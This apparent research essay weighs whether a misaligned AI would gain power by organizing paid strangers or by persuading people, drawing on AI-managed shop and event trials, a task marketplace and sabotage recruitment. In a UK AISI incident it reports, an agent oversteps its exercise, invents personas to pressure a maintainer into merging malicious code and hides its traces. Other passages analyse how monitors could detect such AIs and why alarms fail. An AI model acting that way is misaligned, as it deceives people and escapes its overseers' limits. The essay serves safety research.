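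Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a staff member told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

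Many headlines exaggerated when they called this the first time an AI fired someone. Andon Labs admitted that it had to remind Luna to act, and the question about the right fit hinted at the answer. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier.

Luna's failure was mainly one of enforcement, since it knew about at least some of the lateness but did not penalize it. In the compliance condition, a high chance of being caught makes no difference if the penalty is zero. A cheap attendance program could have counted three late arrivals and sent the warning.

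Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven leading AI models. The most capable ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and the weaker ones were more hesitant. Luna's eventual decision therefore wasn't a quirk of one model, but the replay doesn't show whether the other models would have noticed the problem on their own, which Luna failed to do.

The Next Web reports that Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs said in its announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, that it was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the decision. Andon Labs is probably right, since it ran the shop. Luna has used more than one model, which may explain the confusion.

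The shop's finances are also unclear. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, mentions "significant financial losses" but gives no amount. TIME, as quoted by NDTV, reported that Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of $38,814. Some of that money presumably went on stock still on the shelves. Rent alone, at $7,500 a month, would come to $37,500 over five months, so the balance may not reflect all the rent and wages. The shop hadn't made a profit, but Andon Labs says it never expected one, and the figures are weak evidence of how well Luna managed its staff.

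Luna stayed lenient after the dismissal. In July, when it was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as "no issue".

Luna may have been lenient because it couldn't keep track of its staff, in which case a misaligned AI built on the same model would have the same trouble. Or its training may have made it patient and forgiving, in which case an AI with other goals might be much harsher. The lost handbook supports the first explanation. The cheerful reply in July fits the second better, because Luna had just heard from the employee and knew when the shop was meant to open.

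People may also find an AI manager easy to persuade, in which case it would struggle to hold its recruits to deadlines. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version made more money, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors.

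### Two events in San Francisco

The AI Village, a project by the non-profit AI Digest, gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared chat room and lets the public watch them work. In 2025 four of the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and 23 people came to the event on 18 June.

The agents made the website, the slides and the sign-up form, and advertised on Twitter, but they spent weeks looking for a venue without finding one. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* counts just eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue that replied would have charged $7,500, and the agents had no money. OpenAI's o3 model had made up a budget and also made up a list of 93 contacts. All four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. The project's staff eventually told them to give up on venues and pick a park.

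The agents found helpers much more easily. A stranger in the chat offered to phone a library for them. When they needed someone to run the event, one agent emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Another agent posted the request on Twitter, and an event organizer called Larissa Schiavo volunteered and got the job. This supports the view that willing people are easy to find, at least for a harmless and slightly famous cause. The agents had more trouble working out what they needed people to do.

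AI Digest tried again in June 2026 with newer models, a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time. Planning went far better, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. On the first day, Schiavo suggested two venues, the agents chose one, and she signed the rental agreement. The agents caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. One agent tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found an activity that would have left such a guest stuck.

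More than 70 people signed up for the 2026 event, but only 15 came. Free events often have many no-shows, and nobody ran a similar event with a human in charge, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed to the low turnout. Attendance is also a poor measure of organizing skill, because filling a room is an additive task, like collecting votes, and depends a good deal on whether the event sounds fun.

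The evening was a better test of coordination. Schiavo asked for instructions, and the agents put a running order at the top of her task list. But when she gave the signal for the welcome, the agent due to speak first was busy reorganizing its memory and took 69 seconds to respond. Another agent missed its turn twice, and Schiavo suggested improvising. Earlier that day, two agents had made or announced the same one-page guide for helpers.

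The agents also knew little about what was happening in the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent confidently called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth and a third a blank white rectangle. A human manager who walked in would have recognized the hanger at once, and would also have noticed a bored guest or a helper with nothing to do.

At the 2025 event, people had to stop the agents from pursuing things that didn't exist, while at the 2026 event they mostly had to make up for slow replies. The difference doesn't show how much the models had improved, because the agents also had more money and professional help the second time.

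### Strangers for hire

An AI that needed many short jobs done could use an online marketplace instead of hiring staff. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, invites AI agents to pay people for physical tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, since a single listing could have hundreds of places. The median pay was $25 per worker.

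Software had posted 99 of the listings, about a third, through channels meant for programs. An AI may not have decided to post them, since a person can write a short program that submits listings or tell an AI agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, but a simple program could do that too. They may also have missed some automated listings, because software can operate an ordinary web browser.

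The jobs ranged from trivial to criminal. One job, posted by an automated system, was to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software would collect it. Others were to create email accounts in bulk or to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six types that total 35 listings, but elsewhere in the paper they count 51.

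Another listing asked someone to bring a cold drink to a man at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as an AI agent arranging a physical delivery with no apparent human review. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes more of the listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". David seems to have been the agent's owner, so the listing may have been a joke or a demonstration. There is no record of whether anyone brought the drink.

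The paper reports that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled. This is probably wrong, because the paper also classes 168 listings as open and 50 as cancelled, and its next sentence treats the 295 as individual places. If 295 of the 12,049 places were filled, the fill rate was about 2.4%. Another table in the paper gives even lower rates, 0.8% overall and 0.3% to 0.4% for listings that software posted.

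The paper gives the number of applications as about 30,000 in one passage and 51,000 in another, and either total is at least two for every opening. If these applicants were serious, willingness to work wasn't the main obstacle, which helps the case for organization. But many of the people posting jobs may never have intended to hire anyone. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The site was also two weeks old and in the news, so many of the people posting jobs and applying were curious about it. Krook mentions that some users called the site a scam.

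Workers on the site may know little about their employer, since all 99 listings that software posted were labeled "human". Krook argues that people hired this way could unknowingly help commit a crime, and that it would be unclear whom to hold responsible. Krook makes a legal argument and offers no evidence on whether an AI could carry out such a plan.

### What human recruiters have managed

Russia's recruitment of saboteurs in Europe gives an idea of what organizers can get strangers to do without ever meeting them. The recruiters found people through messaging apps and often paid them, and many recruits had no previous link to Russia.

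Some of the attacks caused damage. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine, causing losses of about £1 million. In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager started a fire in an IKEA shop in Vilnius, Lithuania. Other plans failed. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 people of spying for Russia, and prosecutors said the group had prepared to derail trains carrying aid to Ukraine.

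Police caught many of the recruits. In October 2025 a British court jailed six men over the London fire and gave their leader, Dylan Earl, 17 years. A Lithuanian court also jailed the teenager. The people who recruited them mostly stayed out of reach in Russia.

The recruiters also had trouble controlling their recruits. Messages from the London case included a complaint that Earl's group had started the fire without waiting for approval. An AI that could answer every recruit immediately might have prevented that, but only if the group had asked.

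This record is better evidence that strangers will do dangerous work for money than that anyone can organize them well. The public mostly hears about attacks that succeeded or recruits the police arrested. Nobody outside the Russian services knows how many people took the money and vanished, or how many turned down the job.

A state can also withstand failures that a misaligned AI might not survive. If five out of ten arson attempts fail, the other five still do damage, and the organizer remains safe in another country. A misaligned AI would not have that protection, and its developers could shut it down if an investigation of one recruit led back to it.

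### Tasking, monitoring and coordinating

AI agents have been best at assigning work. They can break a plan into jobs, write clear instructions and choose suitable applicants, and by 2026 they could do all this within a day. Their mistakes came mostly from false beliefs about the world, such as where a painter lived or whether a mailing list existed. These mistakes do little harm when a person like Schiavo can object, but recruits who didn't know the whole plan might not notice them.

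AI has been less successful at monitoring, although collecting information is already easy. Luna had cameras, messages and a written rule, but didn't combine them. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, since an AI can run an ordinary attendance program and follow its warnings. Work that leaves no digital trace is harder to check. An AI could pay one stranger to check another's work, and the median pay on RentAHuman for checking and photographing things was only $10. But the second stranger might also lie, or ask what the job was for.

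The evidence is weakest on coordination. Luna lost the rota for a very small staff, and the Village agents struggled to speak four lines in the right order. Ride-hailing software matches many thousands of drivers to passengers, but one late driver disrupts only one trip. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can coordinate a hundred people on jobs that depend on one another, where those who think AI would gain power mainly by organizing people expect its greatest advantage. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in far larger numbers, but they were software and could reply to one another at any hour.

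All these trials were also legal and mostly open. Andon Labs employed the workers and used separate software that compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerted the staff. The public knows about the employee's lateness because the lab kept conversation logs. Those logs illustrate Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy.

### What newer models might change

Some of these failures had little to do with the model's intelligence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes a model from its harness, the surrounding software that gives it memory, tools and permissions. Luna lost its handbook at least partly because of the harness, and developers could fix that without a better model, for example by showing Luna its staff rules at the start of every shift. The missed cues at the Village event had a similar cause, and the agent that kept missing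 its turn suggested never reorganizing its memory during a live event.

Newer models will probably make fewer factual mistakes, and the two Village events are early signs of this. But reliability may improve more slowly than the range of things agents can do. Zhu and Cai reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and found that the evidence for agents being able to act in more places was much better than the evidence for their being able to finish jobs, recover from errors and have their work independently checked. They also cite tests in which an agent that sometimes completed a task did much worse when it had to succeed every time. Someone directing many linked jobs needs that consistency.

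Leniency could disappear quickly if it comes from training. Petersson told reporters that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and said this might lead to a future people wouldn't want. The July incident suggests that newer models aren't necessarily stricter, but one late opening is weak evidence.

Better models would help least with problems caused by people. They might recognize a coat hanger and send more tactful reminders before an event, but they would still depend on what workers chose to show them and on whether people kept their word. At least 55 people who said they would come to a party in San Francisco did not.

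## Signs that would tell the two routes apart

If an AI needed help from people, outsiders might be able to tell from its dealings with people how it was getting that help. An AI that could easily find willing people would have little reason to spend months persuading anyone, so most of its dealings should be about work. If the useful people were unwilling, most should be about what they believed and whom they trusted.

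### What each view predicts

An AI that relied on organizing people would probably issue many small paid jobs without revealing how they fit together. One person might rent a storage unit, another might accept a parcel, and a third might carry the parcel to the unit. None of the three would need to know about the others or agree with them. Investigators who traced them would find that the same source had paid them all, but that they didn't share a cause.

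Recruits won by persuasion should have more in common. They would hold similar beliefs, perhaps expressed in similar words, after long and often emotional conversations with the AI. Some would campaign for giving it more freedom, or against switching it off. An AI that focused on winning over a few leaders would instead produce little public advocacy but give unusual attention to people who could approve things. This makes the persuasion view harder to test, because its supporters could explain either a public campaign or the lack of one.

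The table sets out the predictions, with an innocent explanation for each pair. The last four rows cover traces in the world.

| Where to look | If organization matters more | If persuasion matters more | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | AI gets better at making groups finish linked jobs on time | AI gets better at changing minds for months and getting people to take risks | Companies want better managers and sales staff |
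| Behaviour in trials | An agent hires willing people, splits up the work and checks it | An agent works on people who are reluctant or in charge | The agent used the tools it had |
| Jobs and payments | Many small paid jobs that fit together only for the issuer | Few payments and a lot of unpaid help | Market research; a fan club |
| Recruits | They share no cause and may not know of one another | They share beliefs, often in similar words | Gig workers; members of a church |
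| Conversations | Short and practical, about instructions, deadlines and proof of work | Long and emotional | Delivery apps; companion chatbots |
| Public life | Little or no advocacy | Advocacy for an AI, or close attention to a few powerful people | Loyal customers; lobbyists |

Capability tests show what an AI could do, but not what it would choose to do. If AI became superhuman at managing people two years before it could win anyone's lasting loyalty, organizing would be the more urgent danger during that time, but persuasion might still add more to the AI's power once it had both abilities.

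Trials can show which route an agent chooses only if both are open to it. Luna had a budget and a shop to staff, so it hired people, while the AIs in the persuasion experiments could only talk. A fair trial would give an agent some money, a goal that needed human help, and access both to people it could pay to do the work and to people it could persuade to grant what it wanted. Even then, the agent might choose the method it was better at, or the one more familiar from its training data, rather than the one most likely to succeed.

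Some signs fit both routes. An AI might invent people to make a cause look popular, or to reassure a hired worker that earlier workers got their money. Secret accounts, growing funds and efforts to hide from developers would help with either route. Recruits who brought in their friends might be believers or might be earning a referral fee.

Investigators could also mistake persuasion for organization if they looked at later events first. If an AI won over a chief executive, who then gave hundreds of employees small, puzzling jobs, investigators who started with the employees would have to trace those jobs back to the AI's first conversation with the executive to learn how it got its power. If neither organizing nor persuading people mattered much, there should be few signs of human help and more signs of stolen access, automated workplaces and AI systems with wider permissions.

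Most of these signs also appear in ordinary life. For example, market researchers pay thousands of strangers for small tasks without explaining the purpose. The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved public advocacy, emotional attachment and shared language.

### The agent and the maintainer

A real case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to use such a table. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise that required them to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

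In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes but a maintainer has to approve them. It looked up the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

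The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

Deception counts as persuasion under the definitions used here, so the approach to the maintainer belongs in the persuasion column. But it matches few of the signs there. The agent was trying to get one person to approve one change, not to make anyone share a belief, become attached to the agent or campaign for AI. The closest match is attention to a few powerful people, since a maintainer has a lot of power over a small piece of software.

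The case also has some features of organization. The invented supporters looked like several people acting together, though a single agent was behind them. The agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. This was a simple form of coordination, but only with other software. No human took a job from the agent, and it had no willing people to direct.

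The case may best fit the view that neither organizing nor persuading people would be decisive. It was mainly a technical attack, though a person controlled some of the access the agent needed. If the trick had worked, the agent wouldn't have needed the maintainer again, so it had no reason to win their lasting loyalty or supervise them.

The comparison is also limited because the agent was trying to complete the exercise, not to gain power. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going outside the permitted task. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. In a later post, AISI (2026) describes the incident as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that a model didn't reliably act as intended and respect its limits. That definition covers agents that break rules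 to complete a task as well as agents that seek power.

It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the same reason, anyone classifying a case should rely more on what an AI did than on its explanation.

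Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one run in 35, or about 3%. Those rates come from a hard exercise with open internet access and no filters, and AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

### Why most alarms would be false

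AISI already knew which computers its agents were using, but a marketplace or a bank would have to pick out a misaligned AI from a huge number of ordinary customers. Signs that seem suspicious in a single case can be nearly useless at that scale.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people or programs issuing tasks online is a misaligned AI. Suppose also that 30% of those AIs issue small jobs that fit together only for them, and that 1% of ordinary issuers do the same because they are moving office, say, or planning a surprise party. These numbers are invented. Out of a million issuers, 100 are misaligned AIs, and 30 of them show the sign. So do 9,999 of the other 999,900. The chance that a flagged issuer is a misaligned AI is

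30 / (30 + 9,999) ≈ 0.3%.

Investigators who looked into all 10,029 would be wrong about 99.7% of them, and they would still miss 70 of the 100 AIs.

Reducing false alarms would help more than finding a sign that more of the misaligned AIs show. Even if all 100 of them showed the sign, the 9,999 false alarms would remain, and only about 1% of flagged issuers would be misaligned. If only 0.1% of ordinary issuers showed it, about 3% of flagged issuers would be misaligned, even at the original 30% detection rate.

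Combining signs can help a lot. Suppose 30% of misaligned AIs and 1% of ordinary issuers also show a second sign, such as never appearing on a call. If the two signs are independent within each group, 9 misaligned AIs and about 100 ordinary issuers show both, so the chance that an issuer with both signs is a misaligned AI rises to about 8%. A third independent sign with the same rates would raise it to about 73%.

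But signs like these are rarely independent. A company that automates its small jobs probably also avoids calls. If 20% of the ordinary issuers with the first sign also had the second, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for the same 9 AIs. The chance that an issuer with both signs was an AI would then be only about 0.4%, so the second sign would have added almost nothing.

A sign with a low hit rate can still be useful if follow-up is cheap. If it cost $5 to ask each flagged issuer who they were and what the jobs were for, checking all 10,029 would cost about $50,000, or roughly $1,700 for each misaligned AI found. That would be worth it if the AIs were dangerous and the check could recognize them. But an AI with a plausible cover story might pass, and almost 10,000 innocent people would have to explain themselves.

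Telling the two routes apart is easier than finding misaligned AIs, because once investigators know that an AI is misaligned, they no longer have to rule out ordinary customers who issue linked jobs. Suppose 60% of misaligned AIs that rely on organizing issue linked jobs, compared with 20% of those that rely on persuading. If the two routes seemed equally likely beforehand, finding such jobs makes organizing 75% likely. Linked jobs could therefore be fairly good evidence of an AI's method even if 99.7% of the AIs they flag as misaligned are false alarms.

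The AIs that investigators catch may not be typical, though. Suppose ten AIs use each route, and investigators catch six of the persuaders, because their followers post in public, but only two of the organizers. Persuasion would then look three times as common as organizing, even though the two were equally common. The record would also leave out the AIs that hid best, which may be the most capable.

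Platforms have a related problem, because each sees only its own customers. If an AI spread twelve linked jobs evenly over four marketplaces, each would see three, which might not look linked. To find the pattern, the marketplaces would have to share data about their users, and they have good commercial and legal reasons not to. The AI's developer might find it more easily, since its logs could include all twelve jobs if the AI was still running on the developer's computers.

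### What developers measure

AI developers publish frameworks that say which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version rated a model Critical, the highest danger level, if it could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

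OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A severe risk is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A risk is net new if nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.

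OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion in other ways: restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and relying on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. These measures mostly address people who misuse a model, or how a model ought to act. None of them tests how persuasive a model could be if it ignored the rules.

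OpenAI's reasoning makes more sense for election adverts than for takeover. Its last criterion requires harm to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. Propaganda fits this badly because it usually works slowly and people can often repair the damage. But a gradual takeover would meet the criterion, however slowly it happened, because it would be impossible to remedy. It is uncertain whether persuasion could lead to such a takeover, but that is a separate question of plausibility.

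thezvi called the decision "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, the framework's term for risks that need more study. A model's opinion of its maker's policy is poor evidence either way. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, whom Fortune (2025) quoted, saw the change more neutrally and thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

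The framework has no category for directing people. The closest is a research category called long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". That would cover the agent's attempt to trick the maintainer. Another research category, on AIs that copy themselves and survive shutdown, includes acquiring resources. An AI could do badly in both categories and still be good at keeping ten willing strangers on schedule.

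This gap is hard to close because OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability require that it be measurable, and a company has less reason to develop a test for a capability it doesn't track. The research categories are meant to solve this problem, and managing people would be a reasonable addition to them.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Neither version had a threshold for a model's ability to direct people.

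Companies revise these documents often. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. In October it reorganized the Model Spec around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists human agency among them, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow the new Model Spec.

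Public trackers outside the companies also tend to name persuasion. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a scenario that combines communication, social engineering and long-range planning. Long-range planning would help an AI organize people as well as manipulate them, so progress in those three skills wouldn't show which ability was growing.

Incident records could help distinguish the two routes if they included whether an AI paid people, what it told them about their employer, and whether they had wanted to help before it contacted them. The OECD database already records the business function involved, listing Luna's dismissal of an employee under human resource management, and could add these details. They would be more useful for this comparison than the label "manipulation", which could cover anything from a fake review to a religion.

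### Testing the two abilities separately

Even a perfect record of what AIs did wouldn't show whether organizing people or persuading them mattered more, because a capable AI would probably do both. An experiment could vary the two abilities separately.

Researchers could openly hire several thousand adults, put them in teams of ten and give each team a harmless week-long project, such as producing a printed guide to every step-free entrance in a town centre. Some members would survey streets, some would check the surveys, and others would draw the maps and get them printed. The jobs should depend on one another, so that if the person responsible for printing is missing, the team can't produce the guide even if the other nine do their jobs well.

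Each team would have an AI manager built on the same underlying model. The managers would come in four versions, combining high or low persuasive skill with high or low managerial skill. To raise persuasive skill, researchers could use the training and instructions that worked in the earlier persuasion experiments. To raise managerial skill, they could give the AI a task tracker, an attendance record and a rule for following up missed deadlines. The low versions would have only a chat window and a description of the project.

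The main measure should be whether judges who don't know which AI managed the team think it has produced a usable guide by the end of the week. Opinions and promises would be easier to collect but are weaker evidence than finished work.

Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Low managerial skill | High managerial skill |
|---|---|---|
| Low persuasive skill | 20% of teams finish | 45% |
| High persuasive skill | 30% | 70% |

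Better management alone adds 25 percentage points and better persuasion alone adds 10, so management would matter more in this task. Together they add 50 points, 15 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a well-run team loses fewer of the people the AI has persuaded to stay.

Such a study would be large but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 45%, researchers would need about 160 teams in each of those two groups. With four groups of that size, the study would need 6,400 people, slightly fewer than listened in the experiments with champion debaters. Paying each person $100 would cost $640,000. Detecting the extra 15 points from combining the skills would take nearly twice as many teams.

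Researchers could pay half the teams only when the guide was finished, which would make the fee much of their reason to keep working. They could pay the other half on the first day, so that the AI would have to keep people working by other means. They could also vary how much people cared about the project beforehand, since the organization view predicts that management will matter most among people who are already willing, while persuasion should matter more among those who aren't.

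The hardest part would be making the comparison fair. If researchers improved the AI's management much more than its persuasion, management would look more important even if it wasn't. One solution is to define skill levels by human performance, so that "low" means an ordinary member of the public and "high" means one of the best canvassers or project managers. Researchers would also have to test each version separately beforehand, because training an AI to be persuasive might also make its instructions clearer, and giving it a task tracker might make it seem more trustworthy.

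The type of project would also affect the answer. Management matters more when jobs depend on one another, so the researchers should include a task where each person's work simply adds to the total, such as collecting signatures, and one that depends on a single reluctant official. If management helped more with the guide and persuasion helped more with the official, the researchers would learn when each ability matters, which may be more useful than knowing which one helps more overall.

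Everyone in the study would know that an AI was in charge, and could leave at any time and lose only a fee. A misaligned AI might hide its role, threaten people or ask them to break the law. No ethical experiment can include those conditions, which could change the result in either direction. For example, a worker who would happily photograph doorways for $100 might need a lot of persuading to photograph the inside of a data centre.
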